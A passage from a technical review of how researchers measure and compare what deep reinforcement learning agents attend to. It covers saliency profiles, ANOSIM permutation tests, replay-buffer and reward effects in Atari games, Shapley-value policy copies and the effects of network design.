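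R would also be 1 if the mixed distances were only 0.11 to 0.14, because ranks discard the size of the gaps. *PERMANOVA versus ANOSIM*, by the ecological statistics software maker PRIMER-e, gives an example from bird surveys. Sites with poor habitat were farther from good sites than medium sites were, but R was 1.0 for both comparisons. A high R therefore shows that groups are clearly separate, but researchers need the distances themselves to see how far apart the groups are.

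To find out whether R could be high by chance, the researcher shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates it. If b of m shuffles give an R at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, explain why the formula adds one. If the algorithms made no difference, the true labelling would be one more random labelling. With 99 shuffles there are 100 labellings, and the true one would have a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest R. So 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01.

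Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles on 40 agents per game, ten for each algorithm. They report R between 0.80 and 0.93 for the four Atari games, and p = 0.01 for all of them, the lowest p-value possible with 99 shuffles. Their figure captions incorrectly give p < 0.01. The error is small, because 40 agents can be labelled in so many ways that more shuffles would probably give a lower value. According to its documentation, the software they used, scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, defaults to 999 shuffles, which would allow p-values down to 0.001.

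More shuffles cannot make up for too few agents. The four agents in the example can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so p could not fall below one third even though R was perfect. PRIMER-e's *Example*, a worked analysis of animals from a fjord, gives the limits for larger groups. Two groups of three have 10 possible splits, so p cannot fall below 0.1, and two groups of five have 126, which allows a test at the 1 per cent level. Adding frames doesn't help either, because each agent contributes only one profile.

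*Analysis of Similarities*, a documentation page for the statistics package vegan, warns that ANOSIM can also confuse a difference between groups with a difference in spread within them. If PPO agents all had nearly the same profile and DQN agents varied widely around the same average, the test might still find a difference. Because ANOSIM tests all the groups together, a significant result for four algorithms does not show which ones differ. Beylier and colleagues plot the distances for each pair of algorithms, which helps with both problems.

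### Choosing the objects

A profile can only include objects that the researcher has chosen to label. Beylier and colleagues mostly automated the labelling by reading the positions of moving Atari objects from the game's memory and using fixed positions for static ones, but people still decided which objects to include. For Ms. Pac-Man, they included the player, ghosts, lives, fruit and displayed score, but not the pellets that the player has to eat. The profile therefore cannot show whether one algorithm's agents rely on pellets more than another's.

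Fixed positions may cause another problem in Breakout. If the label for the bricks covers the wall's original area, it also covers the gaps left by destroyed bricks, so some of the attention to "bricks" could be attention to tunnels.

The number of objects also affects the statistics. If two agents differ by 0.30 in their attention to the bricks, this adds 0.09 to the squared distance between their profiles. If the researcher instead labels six rows of bricks separately and each row differs by 0.05, the rows together add only 0.015.

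Beylier and colleagues tested some of these effects in a task where a simulated arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. They labelled 100 observations at four levels of detail, from four large objects to every geometric part of the scene, and added labelling errors. The profile was most sensitive to removing an object's label when there were only a few large objects, but more sensitive to swapping labels at the finest level. They used a single trained agent, so it is unclear whether such errors would affect comparisons between algorithms.

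Profiles also leave out relations between objects. One agent might move according to the distance between ball and paddle and another according to the ball's speed, yet both could give 40 per cent of their attention to the ball and 30 per cent to the paddle. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf's 2024 paper partly addresses this with a second metric, which records combinations of objects. A unit counts towards "ball and paddle" if each of these gets more than a quarter of the relevance of the unit's top object and no other object gets any. This shows that the unit draws on both objects, but not whether it computes the distance between them.

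### Choosing the frames

All the agents in a comparison should process the same frames. Beylier and colleagues built such a set by taking three frames from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents and keeping 50 of the 60. A fixed set also avoids a problem in Space Invaders, where an agent that never shoots produces no frames containing its shots.

The choice of A2C could put the other algorithms at a disadvantage. If DQN agents usually open the wall in a different place, they would rarely have seen some of the A2C screens during training, and their saliency on those screens may not reflect their normal play. The selection rules narrow the set further by requiring that every object be present and none overlap, which probably excludes many moments when the ball touches the paddle or a brick.

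To check whether using a fixed set of frames affected the results, Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with frames they generated at each point in training. The final profiles were similar, and DQN and QR-DQN agents still relied heavily on the bricks. The main differences came earlier, in how much attention these agents gave the ball and bricks at around 1 million and 4 million steps. The check therefore supports comparisons of fully trained Breakout agents more than it supports exact values during training. It did not cover the other games.

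Measuring attention on a fixed set of frames isolates changes in the agent's weights, while fresh frames reflect the situations the agent actually gets into.

### Comparing whole maps

Researchers can also compare two saliency maps pixel by pixel, without labelling objects. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used correlation and Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare agents' maps with human attention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in this study, the maps became more similar to human attention as the agents learned.

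Correlation measures whether pixels that score high in one map also score high in the other. It gives the same result whichever map comes first. Kullback–Leibler divergence treats each map as a set of probabilities that add up to one:

D(P, Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

Suppose map P puts half its saliency on each of two regions, and map Q puts 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. D(P, Q) is 0.51 but D(Q, P) is 0.37, so the result depends on which map is the reference. *EML-NET* (2018) notes that the measure is especially sensitive to places that the reference marks and the other map misses. This asymmetry makes sense when the reference is a human gaze map, but when two agents are compared, neither is a natural reference. Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the problem by comparing both maps with their average. Beylier and colleagues used it to measure the effect of labelling errors.

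Studies of human gaze prediction offer some guidance on which measure to use. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) lists correlation among the fairest measures for general comparisons and recommends Kullback–Leibler divergence for models that predict probabilities. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) reports that different measures often rank the same models differently. A claim that two agents attend to similar things is therefore stronger if it holds under more than one measure.

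Whole-map measures keep spatial detail that a profile loses. If one agent's saliency is all on the left end of the brick wall and another's is all on the right, both have a profile of 100 per cent on the bricks, but their maps do not overlap. However, a low correlation between two maps does not show which objects the agents treat differently.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) proposes two further measures: attention diversity, the spatial breadth of an agent's focus, and attention change rate, how much that focus shifts over time. Pandey tested five agents on the platform game CoinRun, including DQN, PPO and agents that earn extra reward for exploring. The paper concludes that the agents rewarded for exploring have broader attention that shifts more, but it gives no formula for either measure and its results table omits both. It also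 describes DQN's saliency as "narrower" in one place and "diffuse" in another. These results are too unclear to support a comparison between algorithms.

Both ideas could still be useful with exact definitions. For example, diversity could be the entropy of a saliency map, which is highest when saliency is evenly spread. Change rate could be the distance between successive profiles divided by the number of training steps between them. Dividing by steps accounts for the uneven spacing of Pandey's five checkpoints, which are 100,000 to 400,000 steps apart.

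### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Some conditions are easy to keep the same because the researcher sets them after training: the frames, the object labels, the saliency method and its settings, and the layer where the calculation starts. Beylier and colleagues kept these the same within each set of tasks, but they used different LRP settings for the Atari games and the simulated arm, so attention levels are not comparable between the two.

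Training conditions are harder to match. The agents need the same network design and screen preprocessing, and the same discount factor if the comparison is about the learning rule alone. Each algorithm also needs several independently trained agents.

Researchers often cannot match agents on both training time and skill. After the same number of steps, one agent may play well while another has barely learned the game, like Pandey's DQN agent, whose rewards stayed low throughout. Choosing agents with equal scores avoids this problem but may mean comparing one early in its training with another that has finished. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents levelled off at about 200 points, half the score of the other three algorithms. Comparing QR-DQN with PPO, which scored about the same, therefore gives better evidence of a difference in attention that skill does not explain.

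## Differences between learning algorithms

The best evidence that the learning algorithm affects what an agent attends to comes from Beylier and colleagues. They trained ten agents per game with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, 160 agents in all, and kept the network design the same. In every game, attention profiles were similar among agents trained with the same algorithm but not between agents trained with different ones. The part of the algorithm responsible is harder to identify, because the four differ in their learning rules, outputs, data and settings.

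### Four algorithms on four Atari games

The ANOSIM statistic R, where 1 means complete separation, was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

Early in Breakout training, agents under all four algorithms shifted attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. The differences appeared later, when DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted attention back to the bricks. By the end, the bricks received about 60 per cent of these agents' attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents.

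DQN agents began relying on the bricks again earlier than QR-DQN agents did, at about the time DQN's scores levelled off near 200. This reliance alone cannot explain the plateau, because QR-DQN agents ended up relying on the bricks just as much and scored about 400.

Part of the gap may come from what the networks output. DQN and QR-DQN output only predictions of future reward, which depends on the remaining bricks. A2C and PPO also output a policy, which can depend mainly on the ball. The value and policy maps of Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent differed in a similar way. An attention profile computed from action values could therefore give the bricks a larger share even if both kinds of agent chose their moves in the same way.

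### Recolouring the bricks

To find out whether the bricks affected play, Beylier and colleagues changed their colour and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

Δr is the change in an agent's score divided by its original score, so an agent whose score falls from 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. Dividing by the original score allows a fair comparison between DQN agents and the higher-scoring QR-DQN agents. Beylier and colleagues tested all ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, averaging each agent's score over ten games in each version.

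Δr approached −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN agents, which means they lost almost all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on agents trained with any of the algorithms, so the DQN and QR-DQN agents were not sensitive to just any change of that size.

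The result rules out the possibility that the difference in attention is only a by-product of how LRP treats different outputs, because the agents that attended most to the bricks did depend on the bricks' appearance. Testing whether the attention itself causes the fragility would require changing the network. The result also doesn't show that A2C and PPO agents are robust in general, because they relied more on the ball and paddle, which Beylier and colleagues did not recolour.

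### The size of the replay buffer

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer in DQN and QR-DQN was one cause of the difference. They trained new Breakout agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, three agents for each size and algorithm. Attention to the bricks was about 60 per cent with the two larger buffers and about 25 per cent with the two smaller ones, close to the level in A2C and PPO agents. Among DQN agents with similar scores, those with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, so weaker play is unlikely to be the reason.

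This is stronger evidence about causes than the comparison of four algorithms, because the learning rule and the type of output stay the same. The buffer setting alone accounts for most of the gap in attention between DQN and the actor-critic agents in this game. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and Beylier and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute to its sensitivity. QR-DQN is also the value-based algorithm that matched PPO's score, so the buffer explains least in the comparison where a difference in skill is not a concern.

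How the buffer has this effect is less certain. Beylier and colleagues suggest that replay amplifies rare but informative events, such as particular brick patterns. But their DQN agents drew 32 stored steps after every four steps of play, so they used each step about eight times on average, whatever the buffer's size. A larger buffer therefore spreads the replays of a rare event over a longer period without increasing their number.

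Another possibility is that a large buffer mixes many different walls in each update, so the network has to look at the bricks to tell them apart. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because A2C and PPO learned from 100 parallel games, which should also contain many different walls. Only a large buffer adds old experience, from policies the agent no longer follows. Similarly, Beylier and colleagues observe that small buffers bring the training data closer to on-policy data. A researcher could test whether old experience matters by keeping the buffer large but filling it only with games played by the current policy.

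### Settings that count as part of the algorithm

The buffer experiment matters for the main comparison because Beylier and colleagues count an algorithm's settings as part of it. These are some of the settings they used for the Atari games:

| Setting | A2C | PPO | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
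| Replay buffer (steps) | none | none | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Replay batch size | – | – | 32 | 64 |
| Steps between target refreshes | – | – | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Even DQN and QR-DQN, whose learning rules are closely related, differ in three training settings as well as in what they predict. The claim that DQN agents attend to the bricks therefore applies to DQN with these settings. The attention of a DQN agent with a buffer of 100 steps looks more like A2C's.

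*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* shows that the discount factor can also change attention. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games with seven discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999, five agents per setting, and computed maps with the Greydanus blur. A discount factor γ gives an agent a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.9999.

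In the Breakout example, saliency was mainly on the ball at a discount factor of 0.9, on both the ball and the remaining lives at 0.99, and mainly on the remaining lives at 0.9999. In Seaquest, agents trained at 0.9 focused on an approaching enemy, while those trained at 0.99 or above also attended to the oxygen bar, which matters later. The shorter horizon improved the score by 15 per cent in Seaquest and 18 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with the usual 0.99. The descriptions of the maps rest on example frames, but they fit what the discount factor does, because an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards has more reason to use information about them.

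Different discount factors could account for some of the difference in attention between Beylier and colleagues' PPO and A2C agents, whose horizons were about 50 and 100 steps. They cannot explain the main difference in attention to the bricks, because A2C and DQN had the same discount factor and still differed by about 40 percentage points.

### PPO agents and human gaze

Guo and colleagues mainly aimed to compare agents with people. They used eye-tracking recordings of expert players who played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look at everything they needed. Because agents often reach situations that experts avoid, Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56 in recordings not used to train it.

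Guo and colleagues compared the PPO agents' maps with these predictions on 100 frames per game. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. Maps from agents that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.92, so the seed had little effect on the maps. They did not report this correlation for agents trained with different algorithms, which would have shown how much the algorithm matters compared with the seed.

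Similarity to human gaze also rose with the score, with an average correlation of 0.81 across ten points in training. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because both tend to rise during training, which would make them correlated even without a link. Guo and colleagues state that the correlations are significant in every game, but their appendix gives p-values of 0.054 and 0.056 for one of the two similarity measures in Breakout and Frostbite. When they repeated the analysis on frames from human play, one measure in Frostbite correlated negatively with the score (−0.46), though not significantly.

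Guo and colleagues then examined the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never learned to score, their maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones. In one example, the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that a person would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze before a failure. Guo and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a failure of perception and the second as a poor decision despite good perception. This comparison is useful for choosing frames to investigate, but human gaze is an imperfect standard. People can remember an object without looking at it, and both people and agents may respond strongly to a nearby ghost just because it is dangerous.

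The results were similar in late-game frames that the agents had never reached. Similarity fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appeared, and rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where familiar objects became faster and more numerous.

Guo and colleagues also compared algorithms, using agents that other researchers had already trained. The algorithms included A2C, three value-based algorithms (DQN, Rainbow and C51) and two evolutionary ones (ES and GA), which make random changes to a network's weights and favour the changes that score well. Across 24 agents per game, higher-scoring agents tended to have more human-like maps. The correlation averaged 0.63 over five games, ranging from 0.30 in Frostbite (not significant) to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. Several of the 24 agents shared an algorithm, so they are not 24 independent tests of whether better algorithms produce more human-like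 attention.

Before comparing the maps with human gaze, Guo and colleagues cropped out the displayed game score. They say agents such as DQN attend to the score because these agents predict values. Cropping makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes a difference between value-based agents and other agents. That difference supports the idea that some of DQN's attention to the bricks in Breakout comes from having to predict reward.

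### The Atari Model Zoo

Some of those ready-made agents came from an earlier project, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018). It released agents for 55 games from seven algorithms, with at least three training runs for each. The algorithms were A2C, IMPALA, DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X, ES and a genetic algorithm, but not PPO. All the networks used the convolutional layers of the standard Atari design, though some had different output layers.

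Such and colleagues examined the first-layer weights, which connect directly to the four input frames, rather than computing saliency maps. In the DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C networks, the weights on the latest frame were larger than those on the three earlier frames. The evolutionary networks lacked this pattern. This suggests that the type of learning affects how much a network uses past frames, although later layers can amplify or cancel what the first layer passes on.

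Such and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a single frame of an agent's play. Its average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five of the 13 games tested. In Seaquest, it often confused A2C with the two evolutionary methods because all three had learned the same poor strategy. They tested the classifier on a fifth of the collected frames and do not report keeping whole training runs out of its training data, so it may have learned to recognise particular agents as well as algorithms. Even so, agents trained with different algorithms evidently reach different screens.

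In another test, Such and colleagues added noise to the screen. Methods that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than value-based methods. But the value-based methods usually scored higher without the noise, so the result could reflect how well the agents played rather than how they had learned. Beylier and colleagues' recolouring test avoids this problem for one pair of algorithms, QR-DQN and PPO, because their agents had similar scores in Breakout. Only the QR-DQN agents failed the test.

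### Reward design

Rewards can change attention as much as a change of algorithm can. Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on three versions of Pong that they built themselves:

| Version | Balls | Reward for the first ball | Reward for the second ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | +1 for getting it past the opponent, −1 for missing it | – |
| Distractor | 2 | Same as baseline | None |
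| Dual | 2 | Same as baseline | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

Both balls start in the middle and move towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first.

Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents per version through training. In all three versions, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play.

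Among 50 agents from each version at the end of training, distractor agents attended most to the first ball and dual agents to the second. The two groups were almost completely separate, with an R of 0.97. The dual agents' preference makes sense because hitting the second ball earns a point at once, while hitting the first earns one only if the opponent then misses it, and the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow that ball. The second ball also moves differently in the dual version, which may also contribute to the preference.

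Beylier and colleagues next tested whether agents acted on this preference. They tested 20 agents per version, and in each of 100 trials an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that received more of their attention. Distractor agents still went for the unrewarded ball in some trials and gave it some of their attention, which Beylier and colleagues interpret as attention to an irrelevant cue. The agents' choices support this interpretation, since going for the unrewarded ball meant missing the rewarded one. But some attention to the unrewarded ball would be useful even to a perfect player, who has to tell the two apart.

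The agents may have difficulty telling the two balls apart, because the software turns each frame grey before the agent receives it. One ball is nearly white and the other yellow, but the usual conversion formula gives them brightness values of 236 and 226 on a scale that runs to 255. This weakens one of the controls, in which Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with the two colours swapped. They found the same pattern of attention and concluded that the preference did not depend on colour, but the swap changed each ball's brightness by only about 4 per cent of the scale, so it could hardly have had much effect. They also cite their appendix as evidence that these agents' choices stayed the same, but it shows only the agents' attention profiles.

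The choice test is still good evidence that attention and behaviour are associated here. Since every agent learned with A2C, it also shows that an attention profile can't identify the learning algorithm unless the reward is the same.

### Agents that reward themselves for exploring

Pandey's CoinRun study compared DQN and PPO with three agents that receive extra reward for exploring. ICM earns this reward when it fails to predict what the next screen will be like. RND trains a network to imitate the output of a random network, and earns more reward where the imitation is poor, usually in unfamiliar places. Transformer-RND combines PPO and the RND reward with a transformer.

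Pandey reports that the exploring agents have broader attention and that on-policy agents shift their attention more during training than off-policy agents do. The second finding would be relevant to the replay buffer's effect in Breakout, but the evidence for it is weak. The DQN agent barely learned the game, which could explain why its attention changed little. The causes are also hard to separate because Transformer-RND differs from DQN in its network, learning rule and rewards.

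Pandey's paper does not report repeating the training with different random seeds, so the differences could come from the five individual agents rather than their algorithms. Each agent trained for a million steps on the same ten levels. Pandey compared the saliency maps mostly by eye and chose ICM and DQN for the main illustration because they contrasted most clearly. The results table gives ICM a coverage of 37.6 per cent and DQN 28.1 per cent, but the paper describes coverage as a property of the saliency maps in one place and of exploration in others. Pandey did not test whether changing what an agent attended to would affect its play. The study is best treated as a source of hypotheses, which researchers could test by adding a curiosity reward to PPO without changing the network.

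### Shapley values and simple copies of a policy

Some researchers compare agents without drawing maps. One approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are input features and the result is the policy's output. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

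C is a set of features other than i, |C| is the number of features in it, and v(C) is the output when only those features are known. The formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much adding feature i changes the output.

This solves a problem with object removal when two chess pieces protect the same square. If protection is worth 1, each piece adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each piece averages 0.5 instead of the 0 it gets from object removal.

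SILVER, a method introduced by Li, Siddique and Cao in 2025, uses Shapley values to build a simple copy of a policy that people can read. The original version handled tasks with two actions and a few named inputs. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, which have 9 and 18 actions. Their method has five steps:

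1. Convolutional layers reduce each screen to 16 numbers, which serve as the features.
2. The software computes the features' Shapley values for the situations an agent meets in 1,000 games.
3. It sorts these sets of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. For each pair of clusters, it finds a situation about equally far from both and records what the agent does there.
5. It fits a decision tree or a regression formula to those situations.

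Qian and Zhao found that the most influential features in Ms. Pac-Man were feature 12 for PPO, features 13 and 14 for DQN, and feature 11 for A2C. These results are hard to interpret as a difference in attention because, as Qian and Zhao acknowledge, the features have no known meaning. Each agent also appears to compute its features with its own network layers, in which case feature 12 in one agent need not correspond to feature 12 in another. For example, two agents could rely on the position of the same ghost but encode it in differently numbered features.

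The simple copies also learned from very few examples. Each Ms. Pac-Man copy learned from 36 situations, one for each pair of the game's nine actions. A copy that usually chose the same action as the original did not always play well. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression copy of the PPO agent agreed with it 82.9 per cent of the time but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree copy of the DQN agent agreed with it only 54.7 per cent of the time but scored slightly higher than the original.

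In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the clusters and trained the copies on every situation the agent met. They still computed Shapley values, but only to describe which features mattered. The table gives each copy's score as a percentage of the original agent's. LunarLander is a simulated landing task.

| Task | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
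| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. If an agent favors actions 2 and 8 about equally, the formula may output action 5, which could be a different move altogether.

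The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those agents only ever repeated a single action. Any copy can reproduce this behavior perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly disregard the result. Such agents are also a problem for comparisons of attention, because we can't learn anything useful about which inputs guide a network's choices if it always gives the same answer.

In LunarLander, the PPO agent's copies came closer to its score than the DQN and A2C agents' copies came to theirs. PPO might have learned a simpler policy, but Qian and colleagues describe the other two agents as weaker, so the difference may again reflect skill. The DQN agent's logistic regression copy scored nearly twice as much as the agent but chose the same action in only 73 per cent of situations, so its high score is little evidence of how DQN plays. LunarLander is still better suited than Atari to comparing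 Shapley values between algorithms, because its inputs are physical quantities, such as speed, angle and whether a leg is touching the ground, that mean the same thing for every agent.

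## Differences between network designs

Comparing agents with different networks is harder than comparing agents with different learning algorithms, because a network's layout affects its saliency map before the agent has learned anything. Two agents with different layers can therefore have different maps even if they use the screen in the same way. Beylier and colleagues avoided this problem in their Atari comparison by using the same layers for all four algorithms.

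### How the layout shapes a map

One influence is the receptive field, the patch of input pixels that a position in a layer can depend on. It grows with each convolutional layer:

new width = old width + (k − 1) × j

Here k is the width of the layer's filters, and j is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. The standard Atari network's patches therefore grow from 8 pixels wide to 8 + 3 × 4 = 20, and then to 20 + 2 × 8 = 36. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a width of 141 pixels for Impala, a deeper network that many reinforcement learning researchers use. Impala's input is often only 64 pixels wide, so a single position in its last grid can spread saliency over the whole picture.

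The filters in the first layer of the standard Atari network overlap, so most pixels fall within four filter positions, but a corner pixel falls within only one. Before training, an object in the corner therefore tends to receive less saliency than the same object in the middle. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches that don't overlap and turns each into a token, a list of numbers for its attention layers to process. This removes the bias, but a patch border can split an object between two tokens.

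A transformer's attention weights also differ from a convolutional network's saliency, which depends on the output being explained. The transformer computes each head's weights once per frame, so the attention map is the same whether a researcher wants to explain a move to the left or to the right. The top-down attention maps of Mott and colleagues are likewise the same for every action.

### Using one method for every network

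The best way to compare agents with different network designs is to apply the same input-level saliency method to all of them. For example, a researcher could blur the ball in the same 50 game frames for each agent and measure how much its action probabilities change. Probabilities are better than raw action scores because one design may produce larger scores than another. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is less suitable because it needs a sharing rule for each type of layer, and transformers have layers that convolutional networks lack.

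Saliency maps made with the same method are the same kind of measurement, but a network's design still affects them. Suppose the ball receives 10 per cent of one network's saliency before training and 25 per cent of another's, and both reach 40 per cent after training. The final shares are equal, but training added 30 percentage points in the first network and 15 in the second. Measuring untrained copies of both designs would reveal this difference. Blurring might also disrupt one design more than the other simply because the blurred picture is unfamiliar.

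The result can still depend on which saliency method the researcher uses. Beylier and colleagues' Pong agents showed the same preference between the two balls under every method tested, but those agents all had the same network design. Methods may agree less when designs differ.

### Image resolution in Impala and Impoola

Trumpp and colleagues compared two networks that differ in a single step. Impala and Impoola have the same 15 convolutional layers, which turn the picture into a grid of features. Impala then flattens the grid, passing on every feature at every position. Impoola uses global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole grid:

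e_c = (1/HW) Σ m_c(i, j)

Here m_c(i, j) is the strength of feature c at position (i, j) in a grid of H rows and W columns. For a 96-pixel picture and the middle of the three network sizes tested, the grid has 12 by 12 positions with 96 features each, so Impala passes 13,824 numbers to the next layer and Impoola passes 96. That layer has about 3.5 million weights in Impala, 80 per cent of the network, but only about 25,000 in Impoola.

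The researchers trained both networks with PPO on Procgen-HD, their version of a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Procgen-HD can draw the same scene at different resolutions without showing more of the level. In the main experiment, agents trained on 200 levels and then played 2,500 episodes on levels from the full range. The researchers did five training runs per game. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means optimal play.

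Impoola's test score rose with resolution at every network size, reaching 0.674 at 112 by 112 pixels, 28 per cent above Impala's best of 0.527 at 80 by 80. Most agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels, so the networks differed mainly in how well they generalised. For the largest Impoola network, the gap between training and test scores shrank from about 0.30 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112. The gains were greatest in games with small or distant objects, such as Starpilot, where the player's aircraft faces small, fast projectiles.

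To see whether attention changed too, Trumpp and colleagues computed gradient maps in Starpilot, one for the log-probability of an action and one for the state value, and took their absolute values. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, capping it at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels would not set the scale. Pixels above 0.1 counted as attended. Mask sparsity is the share of pixels below that threshold, so a higher value means saliency covers less of the screen.

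Impoola's policy sparsity rose from about 0.72 with 64 × 64 pixel inputs to 0.82 with 112 × 112 inputs. Its policy therefore attended to more pixels, about 2,260 instead of 1,150, but a smaller share of the screen. Impala's policy sparsity stayed roughly constant on test levels, and value sparsity changed little in either network. In the example frames, Impoola's policy maps concentrated on the player's aircraft, nearby enemies and projectiles, while Impala's were diffuse.

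Trumpp and colleagues suggest that more focused attention helps explain the better performance at high resolution. The two occurred together, but the researchers measured sparsity in only one game and at one network size. Sparsity also does not show which objects receive the saliency, so the claim about enemies and projectiles is based on inspecting examples.

The scaling makes the measure harder to interpret. A pixel with a slope of 0.15 counts as attended if the map's cap is 1, but not if the cap is 2. Sparsity can therefore rise because the network has become more sensitive to projectiles, even if its sensitivity to the background hasn't changed. The maps also came from five episodes of each agent's own play. Procgen-HD could have drawn the same scenes for every agent, which would have made the comparison fairer.

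Pooling itself might cause part of the difference. Impoola's average gives every grid position the same weight, whereas Impala starts with separate random weights for each position, which could scatter its gradients. The sparsity of untrained networks would help to test this, but Trumpp and colleagues do not report it. The fixed receptive field is a less convincing explanation. It spans 220 per cent of the picture's width at 64 pixels but about 125 per cent at 112, and this relative shrinkage might narrow the maps without any learning. However, Impala has the same receptive field and its sparsity did not rise.

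Impoola may also generalise better because it has far fewer weights with which to memorise training levels than Impala, which flattens its final grid. When the researchers cut the output of Impala's large layer from 256 numbers to 50, training scores fell but test scores improved. Adding a fourth block of convolutional layers, which shrinks the final grid, also helped. They suspect that this kind of compression accounts for part of Impoola's advantage. Measuring sparsity in these altered Impala networks would be a good test. If they generalise better while their maps stay diffuse, the improvement does not require focused attention.

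### Network depth in early Breakout agents

An earlier study compared three networks trained with DQN on Breakout. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to track the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, which they defined as the cleared parts of the wall's two end columns. They did not track the remaining bricks. Their measure corrects for an object's size:

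r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object's score is its share of the relevance divided by its share of the frame. A ball that covers 0.1 per cent of the frame and receives 2 per cent of the relevance therefore has a score of 20, while an object with average relevance per pixel has a score of 1. The researchers fed the same recorded frames to snapshots of the networks from throughout training, so even networks from early in training processed screens with tunnels.

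| Network | Convolutional layers | Hidden fully connected layer | Relevance during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 DQN | 2 | 256 units | Rose later on the ball and paddle, then highest of the three on the tunnel |
| Standard Atari | 3 | 512 units | Rose on the ball, then the paddle, then the tunnel |
| Small | 3 | None | Rose very early on the ball and paddle, but not on the tunnel |

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the 2013 network's shallower convolutional part slowed its recognition of objects. But that network also has half as many filters in each convolutional layer and a smaller hidden layer, so depth may not be the cause. The small network differs from the standard one only in lacking the hidden layer, so comparing those two is cleaner. However, the small network's agents returned the ball only three times out of four. They may have paid little attention to tunnels because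 they rarely played well enough to benefit from one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also varied the size of the replay buffer. With 50,000 steps, relevance moved to the tunnel early and gradually but stayed lower than with 1 million. With 5 million, it moved later and more abruptly, and ended up more concentrated there. The lower relevance with the smallest buffer fits the experiment by Beylier and colleagues, in which small buffers reduced attention to the bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues propose that a small buffer holds too few late-game situations for the agent to learn the tunnel strategy, while a very large one delays learning it by keeping poorly played early games for longer.

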